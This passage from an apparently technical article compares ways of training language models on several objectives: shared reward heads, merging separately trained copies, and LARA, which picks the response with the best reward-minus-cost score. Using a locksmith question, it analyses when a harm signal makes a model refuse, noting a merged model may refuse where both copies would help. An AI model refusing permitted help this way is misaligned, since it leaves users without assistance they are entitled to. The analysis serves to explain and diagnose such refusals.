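The three single heads are more useful for explaining behaviour. Their scores differ by less than 0.01, about as much as results vary between repeated runs, and the truthfulness head is not the most truthful of the three. Most of the improvement must therefore lie in the network they share. In a separate mathematics experiment, the share of engaging explanations rose from 59% after supervised training to 87% with the accuracy head, which was not trained on any pairs chosen for engagement. The engagement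 pairs probably changed that head's output through the shared layers. The difference between two heads' logits shows how their predictions for a token differ, but a head's name is a poor guide to what the model learned from its objective.

Using two heads increased the time per response by 13% and memory by 7%, which is a reason to merge them. Because the heads are linear, averaging their weights into one head gives exactly the same outputs as averaging their logits, but it completely removes the separation between them.

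### Merging separately trained models

Training a separate copy of the model on each objective avoids the problem of shared updates. The developer then averages the copies' weights. If $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta_k$ the weights after training on objective $k$, the merged model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_k w_k (\theta_k - \theta_0).$$

Merging models takes one trained model per objective, whereas training on a summed reward takes one for every balance between the objectives, as He and colleagues point out in their paper on Multi-Objective Control. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a merged model scored 0.613 for helpfulness, 0.322 for honesty and 0.215 for truthfulness. It did better than the original model on all three but worse than the separate heads.

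The separate copies give a clean record of each objective's effect, because no other objective influenced each copy's training. A developer can prompt the helpfulness copy and the safety copy about the locksmith and compare their answers. Anyone who has the original, the copies and the merged model can also recover the merging weights, provided that no copy's change from the original is a weighted sum of the others'. Nobody can tell from the merged model alone which part of the change came from which copy, since infinitely many sets of changes have the same weighted sum.

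Even the full set of copies may not explain what the merged model does, because a network's behaviour isn't a linear function of its weights. The merged model may refuse the locksmith even though both copies would help. The copies also don't show the interactions between objectives that Wu and colleagues found in joint training, since each copy shows only what one objective does alone.

### Leaving the model frozen

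The simplest version of LARA, the frozen-model method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, samples several complete responses and returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. To choose λ beforehand, LARA samples responses to a small set of prompts and weights each response in proportion to $e^{(R - \lambda C)/\beta}$. It then searches for the λ at which the weighted average cost equals the limit.

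This makes it unusually easy to work out what would have happened to a single response without the harm signal. Suppose λ is 1 and the question about the door has two candidates: the full answer, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, and the refusal, with a reward of −1 and a cost of −2. Subtracting cost from reward gives −1 for the full answer and 1 for the refusal, so LARA returns the refusal. With λ = 0 it would return the full answer, so the harm signal caused the refusal. This check requires no retraining, because neither signal affected which candidates the model wrote. If all the candidates had been refusals, the explanation for the refusal would have to come from the frozen model's training.

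This version requires generating several responses for every answer and running two scoring models alongside the language model. On Llama-3.2-3B, it was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but *Safe RLHF* had the best overall balance. Steering each token instead of choosing among complete responses made the model less helpful than it was after supervised training alone. With token-level steering, λ is also only a heuristic, because the calculation applies to whole responses.

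A judge whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness largely move together can't show which of the two a method has changed, so it is a poor check on whether a system keeps the objectives apart. In the evaluation, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models' scores. Its ratings of the complete responses also barely changed with λ, although the reward and cost models' scores did.

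A developer could avoid drawing several responses each time by fine-tuning a model on the responses LARA selected. The new model would be trained only on those responses, without the rejected candidates or any scores. The developer could keep the candidates and scores to show why each training example was chosen, but explaining the new model's answer to the locksmith would again require attribution or retraining.
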